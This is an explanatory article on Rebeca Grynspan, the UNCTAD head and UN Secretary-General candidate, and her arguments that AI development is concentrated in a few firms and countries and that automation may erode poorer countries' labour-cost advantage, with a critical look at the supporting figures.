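# Rebeca Grynspan on the concentration of AI capabilities and development

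## Grynspan, UNCTAD and the sources of her views on AI

Rebeca Grynspan (born 1955) is a Costa Rican economist and diplomat. Since September 2021 she has headed the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which does research and advises developing countries on trade. She is also a candidate to be the next UN Secretary-General. In speeches and in the foreword to a 2025 UNCTAD report, she has argued that a few companies in a few countries are building artificial intelligence (AI) and that poorer countries could be worse off as a result.

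Grynspan's case begins with concentration, meaning that a small number of firms or countries hold a large share of, for example, research spending, patents, or the chips and data centres that supply computing power. She then argues that AI may weaken the labour-cost advantage, which is a low-wage country's ability to win production because labour is cheaper there. This advantage matters less if machines do the work. She concludes from both points that developing countries need a say in the rules for AI and access to the computing power to build and run it.

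### Career

Grynspan earned economics degrees from the University of Costa Rica and the University of Sussex, then taught and did research at the Costa Rican university. Before she held any international post, she served in Costa Rica's government as vice-minister of finance from 1986 to 1988 and second vice-president from 1994 to 1998. As vice-president, she also coordinated social policy and, for a time, economic policy, and she ran the housing ministry for the last two years of her term.

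From 2001 to 2006, Grynspan directed the Mexico City office of ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Raúl Prebisch, the Argentine economist who led ECLAC in the 1950s and later became UNCTAD's first secretary-general, argued that the gains from technical progress go mainly to industrial countries and that little reaches the exporters of raw materials. When Grynspan asks who will keep the gains from AI, she is asking Prebisch's question about a new technology, though she talks about data, skills and computing power rather than the commodity prices and tariffs that worried him and his contemporaries.

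She then spent eight years at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main agency for development aid, first as its director for Latin America and the Caribbean and from 2010 as its second-in-command. From 2014 to 2021 she led the Ibero-American General Secretariat, which serves 22 Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries in Europe and the Americas. During that time she also sat on the Global Commission on the Future of Work, which the International Labour Organization set up in 2017. In 2019 the commission called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI at work, in which people make the final decisions.

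António Guterres, the current UN Secretary-General, appointed her to lead UNCTAD in 2021. She is the first woman to hold the post. Her best-known work there was helping to negotiate the Black Sea Initiative, which allowed Ukraine to ship grain from its ports after Russia invaded in 2022. This work was unrelated to AI. In its official biography of her, UNCTAD puts the exports at over 33 million tons and credits the deal with lowering world food prices by 23%. The tonnage is more certain than the price effect, because harvests and energy costs were also moving food prices at the time. The deal needed the continued consent of the governments that had signed it, and it ended in July 2023 when Russia withdrew.

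### What UNCTAD can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly founded UNCTAD in December 1964. Developing countries had complained that the institutions then governing trade and finance (the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) did not suit their problems, and wanted a forum of their own. UNCTAD is based in Geneva and has 195 member states. The web page for its *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) describes UNCTAD's work as data and analysis, consensus-building, and technical assistance.

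As head of UNCTAD, Grynspan could publish figures on who owns AI patents, bring ministers together to debate them, and send staff to help a government draft a technology strategy. She could not fine a company or oblige any state to share its computing power, and UNCTAD's reports have no legal force. Even UNCTAD's most famous achievement, the Generalized System of Preferences, depended on national laws. UNCTAD developed the idea that rich countries should charge lower tariffs on goods from poor ones, but the importing countries had to write the lower rates into their own tariff schedules.

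UNCTAD's head also has little freedom within the UN. In April 2024 Grynspan gave the organisation a new public name, UN Trade and Development. *Re-branding UNCTAD as UN Trade and Development “flawed”* (Kanth, 2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that a senior UN official, Movses Abelian, wrote to her that November to express disapproval. Abelian pointed out that UNCTAD is an organ of the General Assembly and part of the UN Secretariat. The new name is still on the website, next to the old abbreviation.

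UNCTAD is also small and shrinking. In a Reuters interview published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *UNCTAD*, Grynspan said that she and her team had proposed cutting 70 posts in the 2026 budget, from a headcount of about 500 that includes consultants. In January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the organisation. The withdrawal matters more than the budget for an argument about AI, because many of the companies Grynspan has in mind are based in the United States and UNCTAD's influence depends on governments taking part.

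In her statements on AI, Grynspan repeatedly mentions the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body of 43 member states that meets every year in Geneva and advises the General Assembly and the UN's Economic and Social Council on technology. UNCTAD is its secretariat, so UNCTAD's staff prepare its papers and organise its meetings, while the member states negotiate and decide.

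The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024. In it, they committed to widening internet access and cooperating on data, and agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern AI. The compact is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it.

### The 2025 report and who wrote what

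Most of the numbers behind Grynspan's argument come from UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025: Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development*, published in April 2025.

The opening chapter places AI among 17 "frontier technologies", a group of new technologies that also includes green hydrogen and gene editing, and measures their markets and identifies the firms and countries that lead in them. The next chapter, on work and productivity, distinguishes automation, where AI does a worker's tasks in the worker's place, from augmentation, where AI helps the worker do them. Everything Grynspan says about the labour-cost advantage depends on which of these will dominate in poor countries, and how soon.

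In the third chapter, UNCTAD's staff assess how ready countries are, using an index of 170 economies that combines internet infrastructure, skills, research activity, industrial capacity and access to finance. Rich countries hold most of the top places. The least developed countries, those on the UN's official list of the poorest and most vulnerable states, mostly rank near the bottom. The fourth chapter covers national policy, and the fifth covers international cooperation, including a proposal for jointly owned computing facilities.

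Three "leverage points" recur throughout the report: infrastructure, data and skills. Infrastructure includes electricity and internet connections as well as computing power. Data refers to whether a country has enough good data, in its own languages and about its own conditions, to train or adapt an AI system. Skills range from the ability to use a digital tool at work to the expertise to build a model. The three depend on each other. A data centre is of little use without engineers, and engineers with no computing power at home have a reason to emigrate. UNCTAD's staff use the same three headings to describe the AI divide, the gap between countries in the resources they have to use or build AI.

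Grynspan signed the report's foreword, while UNCTAD's staff wrote the chapters. Her views are easily confused with the institution's because news stories tend to attribute the whole document to "the UN" or to its most senior name, and because she repeats the report's figures in her speeches. The best sources for her own views are the foreword, her speeches, her interviews and the statement she submitted as a candidate. Drafters may well have helped with some of these, as is usual at her level, but she put her name to them. The detailed recommendations in the chapters are the institution's. She endorsed the report as a whole by introducing it, but this is weaker evidence that she holds a particular proposal than a speech in which she makes it herself.

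Grynspan has been on leave from UNCTAD since 1 April 2026, with her deputy, Pedro Manuel Moreno of Spain, as acting head, so UNCTAD's statements after that date are not hers, even when they cover themes she made familiar. For example, eTrade for all reported that Moreno, on a visit to China in 2026, warned that supply chains were "becoming increasingly concentrated" and spoke of UNCTAD's work on AI.

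The intended length of the leave is a little unclear. According to UNCTAD's page on Moreno for its World Investment Forum, Guterres designated him as acting head only until 30 September 2026, but on 3 December UNCTAD's website still listed him as Deputy and Acting Secretary-General. A photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026) places Grynspan at the opening of the forum in Doha on 25 October and gives her UNCTAD title. She keeps that title while on leave, so the caption does not show that she had gone back to work. Anything she said in Doha would still count as her own words.

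### The candidacy

She took leave because of the race for Secretary-General. In September 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/327 on the selection process, and in November the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council opened the race with a joint letter. They wrote that candidates with jobs in the UN system should "consider" suspending their work during the campaign to avoid conflicts of interest (United Nations, 2025).

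Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, read "consider" as leaving the choice to him and stayed in his post. Grynspan stepped aside, and in an email quoted in PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she called the decision "simply the consistent one". Her campaign stood to gain from the contrast, but she also gave PassBlue a fairly demanding definition of a conflict of interest. It included visibility through official platforms, media exposure and official travel, as well as the outright misuse of a post. By that standard, a candidate should not use UNCTAD's publications to speak for her.

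Costa Rica's president, Rodrigo Chaves, put her forward on 8 October 2025, and Newsday (2025) reported at the time that formal registration would follow. That happened in early March 2026, so sources give different dates for her nomination; Gulf Times distinguishes the October announcement from the March nomination. The United Nations' *Process 2025-2026* requires each candidate to have a nomination from at least one member state and to supply a vision statement, a curriculum vitae and a disclosure of campaign funding. Costa Rica gave little detail about funding, stating that the money would come from "public and private sources". Grynspan's vision statement includes a position on AI.

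Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the Security Council recommends a candidate for Secretary-General and the General Assembly appoints. The Assembly has nearly always accepted the Council's choice, according to *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. The exception came in 1950, when the Council could not agree and the Assembly extended Trygve Lie's term by three years on its own authority. The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer and may bring any threat to international peace to the Council's attention. The office offers a much larger platform than UNCTAD's, but neither has the power to regulate AI companies.

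Before its formal vote, the Council holds secret, informal straw polls in which each of the fifteen members marks every candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". To win the Council's recommendation, a candidate needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which show how many of them object but not which ones. A red "discouraged" signals a possible veto, but a government can change its mind before the formal vote.

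The Council held its tenth poll on 30 November 2026. According to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Grynspan had 11 votes in favour and 4 against, including two from permanent members. Reuters and the Associated Press obtained the same figures for her. She was the only candidate above the nine-vote line. Two permanent members had also objected to her in each of the earlier red-ballot rounds, on 16 October and 20 November. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, who entered the race late, had eight votes in favour, but permanent members' objections to her had fallen from three to one in ten days.

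The Council had still not agreed on anyone by 4 December, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story lists AI among the issues that divide the permanent members. Guterres's term ends on 31 December. The UN has been without a leader only once before, after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in 1961, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *UN chief frontrunner Rebeca Grynspan faces opposition, Nusseibeh gains ground*. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador, told reporters that all fifteen members wanted a decision this year but that the Council might have to make "contingency plans". Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were now looking at Grynspan and Nusseibeh. He also thought that an empty office in January was becoming more likely each day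 and that new candidates might still enter at the last minute.

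## Concentration: what a few firms and countries hold, and what the figures measure

In her foreword to UNCTAD's 2025 report, Grynspan wrote of a "significant concentration in artificial intelligence development in a few companies and countries". She warned that gaps in digital infrastructure could widen inequality within and between countries. She added that technological progress brings growth but does not by itself lead to a fair distribution of income.

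She made the case again to ministers in Geneva on 21 October 2025, in a speech that UNCTAD published as *UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable* (2025). She credited AI with holding up investment and trade during an uncertain period. It would add trillions to the world economy, she said, and the question was whether this would end up "benefiting all and not just a few". She said that 100 companies, "mostly in developed countries", made over 40% of the world's business investment in research and development (R&D), and that some companies were worth more than Africa's entire GDP. She also described a farmer who could use AI climate forecasts but has no internet connection, a small manufacturer without affordable technology, and a hospital that needs basic infrastructure before it can use AI.

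Grynspan's figures are mostly about who builds AI, while her examples are about who can use it. A country could solve its problems with access to AI and still have little role in building it.

### The argument and the charge of oligopoly

The foreword and the speech contain the start of the argument and its conclusion. The steps in between come mainly from the opening chapter of UNCTAD's report:

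1. A few firms and countries have most of the research spending, patents and computing power.
2. Data, computing power and skills reinforce each other. With more computing power a company can train a model on more data, a better model attracts more users, and those users generate more data.
3. The companies' commercial motives "may not always align with the public interest". They may, for instance, prefer AI that replaces workers to AI that helps them.
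4. Latecomers will therefore fall further behind unless governments act.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, because without it a concentrated industry might eventually spread out on its own. UNCTAD's staff describe how the reinforcement works but do not measure how strong it is.

UNCTAD's policy brief *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (June 2025) says that the dominance of the multinational technology companies "may be considered an oligopoly", a market with only a few powerful sellers. It points to these companies' purchases of promising rivals and investments in them. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2019. The companies also hire much of the talent. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in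 2020. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies other than the Defense Department spent $1.5 billion.

This is good evidence that the companies are large and hard to compete with for staff. Showing that they form an oligopoly would require data on market shares or prices, and UNCTAD concedes in a footnote to the 2025 report that reliable data on market shares and profits in frontier technologies are not readily available.

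A year later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave some market shares. The panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, found that a single company has 80% or more of the world market at several stages of the AI supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing chips for AI. In cloud computing, and in selling access to large AI models, the three biggest companies together have over 60% of each market. So the tightest bottlenecks are in chips rather than AI models, and two of the three chip companies, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, are outside both the United States and mainland China.

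The panel's concerns are similar to Grynspan's. It wrote that firms in such markets can charge well above a competitive price, that countries that rely on taxing labour could lose revenue if production shifts to capital held elsewhere, and that concentrated AI capabilities could undermine democratic accountability. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in a statement published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI.

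### Research spending

Grynspan's supporters quote the 40% figure more than any other, and many of them misquote it. It is a share of all business R&D, including work on drugs and cars. UNCTAD's press release, *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* (2025), correctly describes it as a share of "global corporate R&D spending", as did Grynspan in October. But a news page on UNCTAD's website, *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033*, calls it a share of "global AI research and development". TechCentral.ie's *UN calls for global cooperation to share AI benefits worldwide* (2025) describes it as private investment in AI research, and CADE's *UNCTAD report urges inclusive AI development to avoid global divide* makes a similar mistake.

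Software and computer services, the industry that does most AI development, accounted for 24% of the top 100 companies' R&D spending in 2022, up from 9% in 2012. Pharmaceuticals and biotechnology accounted for 23% and cars for 17%. Even the software share includes a good deal besides AI. Meta, for example, increased its R&D spending by more than any other company in 2022, mainly because it believed in the metaverse. AI research may well be more concentrated than business research in general, but the 40% figure doesn't measure that.

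It is also somewhat unclear what the 40% is a share of. UNCTAD took it from the 2023 edition of the European Commission's *The EU Industrial Research & Development (R&D) Investment Scoreboard*, which ranks the 2,500 companies that spend most on R&D. In the 2025 report, the figure directly follows one for those companies, so a reader could take it as a share of their spending. It would then be only about 32% of the world's business R&D, because the 2,500 companies account for about 80%.

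The Scoreboard's own numbers rule this out. The top 50 companies spent €488.6 billion, or 39.1% of what all 2,500 spent. The Commission's researchers found that the average company in the top 50 spent 55% more than the average company in the top 100. The top 100 must therefore have spent about 2 × 488.6 ÷ 1.55 = €630 billion, or half of the 2,500 companies' €1,250 billion. If the 2,500 account for 80% of world business R&D, the top 100 account for about 40%. The European Commission's infographic for the same edition, *Industrial R&D investment hits record figures* (2023), puts the 2,500 companies' share at 86%, which would raise the top 100's share to 43%. Grynspan's "over 40%" is correct on either basis.

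This kind of concentration is not growing, though. In the European Commission's *The 2017 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2017), the top 50 companies had 40% of the listed firms' R&D spending and the top 100 had 53%, both slightly higher than in 2022. The mix of home countries has changed. US firms' share of the top 100's spending rose from 39% in 2012 to 49% in 2022, and Chinese firms' share rose from 2% to 13%, while Japanese firms' share fell from 20% to 8%. China is the only developing country with a company in the top 100.

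China's rise is evidence against the claim that latecomers cannot catch up, but it is only one case. Few developing countries have a home market as large or a government that can spend as much.

### Patents

According to UNCTAD, China and the United States account for about two thirds of frontier technology patents and 60% of AI patents from 2000 to 2023. They produce only about a third of the scientific articles, so published research is less concentrated than patents.

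UNCTAD's staff counted AI patents by searching titles, abstracts and claims for "ai" or "artificial intelligence". This method can include a household appliance patent that mentions AI in passing and miss a neural network patent that never uses either term. It also counts every filing equally. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, which reports on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts China's share of the world's AI patents at 74.2%, but reports that American patents receive more than half of the citations in later patents. China leads in number and the United States in influence, which a combined share for the two countries doesn't show.

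### Computing power

UNCTAD's staff measured computing power using TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. In the June 2024 edition, the United States had about a third of the machines and more than half of their combined performance. China had 80 machines, with less than a tenth of the combined performance of the American ones.

The Chinese figure is out of date. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list in first place at 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a billion billion calculations per second), according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is almost 12% of the list's total of 18.74 exaflop/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), so China must now have more than a tenth of the American performance. The ten fastest machines were the same in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

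A bigger problem is that the ranking is a poor measure of AI capacity. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test designed for scientific computing. Only 277 of the 500 machines in June used accelerators, the type of chip companies use to train AI. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought LineShine might be a better indication of Beijing's wish to appear self-sufficient than of its place in the AI race.

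The United Nations panel used a better measure, the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips, public and private. In 2025 the United States had 75% of their computing power, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These shares are approximate because some clusters are secret, but AI computing is still considerably more concentrated than the supercomputer ranking suggests. The panel's figure therefore supports Grynspan's argument better than the one in her organisation's report.

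Computing power matters so much because training is expensive. The cost of training a leading model has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to research that UNCTAD cites, and more than half of the development cost goes on hardware.

The panel also counted "notable" AI models released in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from other countries. Private companies made 91% of them. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's index, gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. What counts as notable is a matter of judgement, but the ratio between the two countries is almost the same in both counts.

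### Investment, market value and the $4.8 trillion forecast

In 2023 the United States attracted $67 billion of private investment in AI, 70% of the world total, against $7.8 billion for China and $1.4 billion for India. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American figure for 2025 at $285.9 billion. China's was $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web, so the United States attracted about 23 times as much as China in 2025, up from less than 9 times in 2023. These figures cover only private funds. UNCTAD's policy brief puts state-backed support for Chinese AI-related firms at $210 billion over a decade.

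The American lead in model performance is smaller than its lead in funding. In March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a widely used ranking of AI models, according to CIW.

The comparison between technology companies and Africa is weaker evidence. Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion at the end of 2024. UNCTAD's staff describe this as "close to" Africa's GDP, while Grynspan said "more than". Both versions compare a stock with a flow. A company's market value is what investors would pay today for all its future profits, while GDP is what an economy produces in one year. UNCTAD's staff acknowledge this in a footnote and say the comparison is only illustrative, but neither the speech nor the press release includes that caveat.

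The Scoreboard allows a fairer comparison between companies' R&D spending in the same year. Alphabet spent €37 billion on R&D in 2022. The 22 Indian companies among the top 2,500 spent €4.7 billion combined, and the five Brazilian ones spent €0.6 billion.

Grynspan opened her October speech with the forecast that the AI market would grow 25-fold in ten years. UNCTAD's report projects growth from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, a compound rate of about 38% a year.

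The growth rate comes from a commercial market-research firm, Facts and Factors. UNCTAD's staff collected one market report for each of the 17 frontier technologies. Because the reports covered different years, the staff applied each report's growth rate to the decade from 2023 to 2033. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over ten years. At 30% a year, the market would reach $2.6 trillion, a little over half of the published figure. UNCTAD also warns of double counting, since the technologies overlap.

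Forecasts in this field can also be too low. The same chapter cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment would reach $200 billion by 2025. Private investment in the United States alone was well above that, though the definitions may differ.

Grynspan also said that this growth would add "trillions to world GDP". The forecast is of sales revenue, not GDP. If a chip company sells to a cloud company, which sells computing time to a software company, both sales count in full as revenue, but GDP includes only the value that each company adds. A forecast of the market's size also cannot show who will get the money, which was her question.

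### Building AI and using it

UNCTAD's staff separate the ability to develop AI from the ability to adopt it, and sort countries into four types. Leaders are strong in both, practitioners adopt AI well but develop little, creators do the reverse, and laggards are weak in both. They measure the skills needed to adopt AI by the share of working-age people with higher education, and the skills needed to develop it by the number of programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, relative to the working-age population. The least developed countries score low on both.

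These are rough measures, and the second doesn't reflect the advantage of size. India and China have few GitHub programmers relative to their populations but the largest totals after the United States.

UNCTAD's readiness index combines the ability to take up new technology with the ability to build it. The United States, Sweden and Britain are the top three, and Singapore is fifth. China ranks first in the world for R&D activity but 101st for internet infrastructure, which puts it 21st overall, behind Ireland in ninth place. India is third for R&D, 113th for skills and 36th overall. The index covers 17 technologies and is a better guide to how widely a country could take up new technology than to whether it could build a leading AI model. Brazil, China, India and the Philippines all rank higher than their incomes would predict.

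For Grynspan's farmer, adoption matters most. The farmer needs a phone signal and a forecast in the right language, and it makes little difference whether the model comes from California or Hangzhou.

### Would open models solve the problem?

The main objection to her argument is that it does not matter much if only a few companies build AI, because other countries can still use it, just as most countries benefit from aircraft without making any. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model. A ministry in a poor country can use such an open-weight model without paying for its training.

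The United Nations panel accepts much of this. Its members note that open-weight models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and that the developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. UNCTAD also favours open models, and recommends open data and open source in the press release for its 2025 report.

But countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and ...", the panel's members write. They rate outsiders' control over an open-weight model as only medium, because outsiders can adapt it but cannot reproduce it without the training data and code. Control matters for language, for example, because AI developers serve only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.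 A local team can improve on this by adapting an open model, if it has the data, computing power and engineers. However, users can also strip out an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse.

The objection is strong on who can use AI, and open models probably make Grynspan's examples easier to solve than one would expect from her figures. It is much weaker on who earns the profits and who decides what to build next. It also depends on a few companies continuing to publish good models, which they are not obliged to do, although they cannot take back those already released.

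As a remedy, Grynspan called in October for faster diffusion of AI, but much of the technology that would spread belongs to the large companies. The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes this criticism of the UN as a whole, arguing that wider use could entrench the concentration the panel warns about if poorer countries rely on private firms for their AI infrastructure. Whether it does will depend on the terms, such as whether a country can move its data and systems to another supplier.

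### Data and environmental costs

UNCTAD had applied the same reasoning to data some years earlier, in its Digital Economy Report 2021. The report appeared within weeks of Grynspan's arrival, so the staff had done most of the work before she took office. They argued that developing countries risked supplying raw data to foreign platforms and then paying for the products made from it, an argument close to Prebisch's old complaint about raw materials. UNCTAD cites the report in its 2025 brief when warning that leading companies could control flows of information and revenue.

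The Digital Economy Report 2024, which UNCTAD prepared under Grynspan, deals with the environmental harm from digital technology. The brief cites it on the energy and water that companies use to train and run AI models and to cool data centres. The report also covers mining for the minerals in digital equipment and the waste from discarded equipment. According to the report, developing countries bear a large part of this harm and receive a smaller part of the gains.

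That is more convincing for some harms than for others. Mining does much of its damage in poorer countries, and climate change affects countries that have no data centres. But most data centres are in the United States, so much of the strain on local water and electricity supplies falls there. Efficiency improvements from AI could also cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2030, according to an estimate in UNCTAD's 2025 report.

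## Labour-cost advantage: how automation could hurt developing countries

Over the past half-century, a number of poor countries, most famously in East Asia, grew richer by using cheap labour to make goods for export. In the opening chapter of its 2025 report, UNCTAD writes that frontier technologies need a lot of capital and "could be labour-saving". It writes that in many developing countries this "could erode the comparative advantage of low labour costs" and put the gains of recent decades at risk. This claim covers all 17 frontier technologies, including robotics. UNCTAD adds that AI could help reverse the trend if it augments workers instead of replacing them.

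### What Grynspan has said herself

The claim does not appear in Grynspan's foreword or in her October 2025 speech on AI. News stories such as Inavate's *UN report says AI could affect 40% of jobs* place it near a quotation from her, but that quotation is about international cooperation.

Grynspan came closest to this argument in a video message to economics students in January 2025. In *Warwick Economics Summit 2025*, Grynspan (2025) said that the traditional path to development through industry was narrowing because of protectionism and, "perhaps more fundamentally", because automation was making manufacturing less labour-intensive. Poor countries would therefore have this problem even without trade barriers, she said. She was talking about automation in general rather than AI. Her point is also broader than UNCTAD's, because it would apply even to a country that kept all its factories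 but got few jobs from them.

She advised countries to look instead to services, e-commerce, the creative economy and clean technology. In another speech in October 2025, she said that developing economies' exports of digitally deliverable services had passed $1 trillion in 2024. But a global survey cited by UNCTAD found that companies had adopted generative AI least in manufacturing and more in service work such as marketing, product development and information technology. The services she recommended may therefore be more exposed to AI than factory work is.

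### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A product takes 2 hours of labour to make. Wages are $30 an hour in the rich country where the customers live and $3 an hour abroad, and shipping costs $10. Making the product abroad saves 2 × $27 = $54 in wages, or $44 after shipping.

If automation cuts the labour to 0.2 hours, the wage saving falls to 0.2 × $27 = $5.40. That no longer covers the $10 shipping cost, so production moves home. This happens once the product needs less than about 22 minutes of labour (10 ÷ 27 = 0.37 hours).

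This leaves out the cost of the machines. The company could also keep making the product by hand abroad, for $6 in wages and $10 in shipping. Automated production at home costs $6 in wages plus the machines, so it is cheaper only if the machines cost less than $10 per product. Low wages therefore give developing countries some protection, but less as machines get cheaper.

Unlike goods, services have no shipping costs, so at 0.2 hours of labour per unit the low-wage country is still $5.40 cheaper and the client has no reason to bring the work home. But the worker abroad now earns $0.60 for each unit of work instead of $6. The country keeps the contract but earns less from it unless clients order ten times as much work.

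### The economics behind the claim

UNCTAD's source is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2021). It defines a technology as labour-saving if it reduces the demand for labour at existing wages, so that wages have to fall. If this happens worldwide, countries that export products made with cheap labour get less for them relative to what they pay for imports. These countries could become poorer even as the world as a whole becomes richer. A government can tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but transfers between countries are voluntary and small.

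The argument depends on AI being labour-saving, which Korinek and colleagues treat as an open question. They also describe forces that could counteract falling wages. As labour gets cheaper, inventors have less reason to save on it, although this effect stops once wages reach subsistence level. New technology may also lead to more investment in equipment that makes workers more productive, which would raise wages in the long run unless another input, such as land, runs short.

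In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) single out China as a possible winner because its economy now depends less on cheap labour. The countries most at risk are those that hoped to follow China's example.

All of this is theory. In a more recent model, from *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), the effect of cheaper AI on exporters' jobs depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily companies can replace workers with AI when AI gets cheaper. If it is above 1, exporters cut jobs, and if it is below 1, they hire more people. The existing estimates discussed in the paper are for traditional capital, not AI.

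Developing countries could also lose by importing AI agents. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a country whose service firms buy agents from foreign suppliers, which the country has to pay for with exports. In the paper's calculations, which use figures for Brazil, buying more agents lowers the value the country itself produces if suppliers have a bargaining share above about 0.15, however cheap the agents are to run. The result assumes that many displaced workers stay idle. Consumers still gain something because the services get cheaper.

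The other main source is *Power and Progress* (2023), a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. UNCTAD's staff cite it for the claim that companies generally develop AI to replace workers rather than help them. If so, this is a choice companies make, and governments might be able to change it.

### How many jobs AI could affect

The figure of 40% of the world's jobs, which appears in most news stories about UNCTAD's report, comes from a 2024 IMF study by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues. They scored each occupation on how closely the abilities it requires match what AI can do. They then used features of the work, such as face-to-face contact and the seriousness of mistakes, to judge whether AI was more likely to help workers or replace them. They applied the scores to the mix of occupations in 125 countries.

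When the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, repeated the 40% figure in October 2026, she counted as "affected" the jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates (Liu, 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*).

UNCTAD presents the IMF figures alongside its own estimates for generative AI alone. Its estimates cover 59 countries and are based on work at the International Labour Organization (ILO). The table shows the percentage of jobs exposed. The country groups differ slightly between the two sets.

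| Countries | All AI: automation | All AI: augmentation | Generative AI: automation | Generative AI: augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 18 | 8 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Emerging or middle-income | 24 | 16 | 1.8 | 13.7 |
| Advanced or high-income | 33 | 27 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

Both the IMF and the ILO-based figures show less exposure in poor countries, where more people farm or do manual work. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* reports the same pattern. But the two sets of figures differ on whether AI will mostly automate or augment the exposed jobs. In low-income countries, the IMF figures show automation affecting more than twice as many jobs as augmentation, while the ILO-based figures show augmentation affecting far more. Much of this difference probably comes from definitions, because the ILO's researchers count a job as automatable only if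 generative AI could do most of its tasks. Neither set is enough to determine whether AI will mainly replace workers in poor countries or help them.

The labour-cost claim could hold even for countries with low exposure at home, because the harm would come through trade. The exposure figures are averages over all of a country's jobs, and export industries often employ only a small part of the workforce. A country of farmers with a few large call centres would have low exposure but could still lose its main service export. The scores also measure AI's abilities rather than those of robots, so they are a poor guide to how automation could affect sewing or assembly work.

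Poor countries may also suffer losses from AI before they see gains. An ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries, summarised by eTrade for all, found that workers whose jobs are vulnerable to automation are often already online, even in low-income countries. Workers who could benefit are not always as well connected. In Latin America, nearly half of the occupations that could gain from augmentation face digital barriers, according to research that UNCTAD cites.

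### Evidence from call centres, software and factories

The best evidence that AI can help low-wage exporters comes from call centres. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-service agents, many of them in the Philippines, an AI assistant that suggested replies. UNCTAD reports that the agents resolved 14% more issues per hour. The newest and least skilled agents gained the most. Agents kept some of the improvement when the software was down, so they seem to have learned from it. Customers also treated the agents better, and fewer agents quit.

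That is good for a country whose advantage is a large supply of inexperienced workers. But if each agent resolves 14% more issues per hour, a company with the same number of customers needs about 12% fewer hours of work. The researchers also warned that the assistant gives companies a reason to hire less skilled people at lower wages, and that a more advanced system might replace the agents entirely. The data are from 2020 and 2021, when AI could do much less than it can now.

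Raymond has since studied hiring, with less encouraging results. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational companies based in the Americas and Europe after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Companies that adopt AI early tend to be growing faster anyway, so comparing them directly with other companies would mislead. The researchers used the dates when the companies' existing contracts came up for review, which were fixed before Copilot existed. Companies were more likely to adopt Copilot after a review.

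Adoption cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% within a year, from about 55 people to 39. The companies did not lay off more people. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. This complicates the view that AI helps beginners most, since a tool can make beginners more productive and still leave companies wanting fewer of them.

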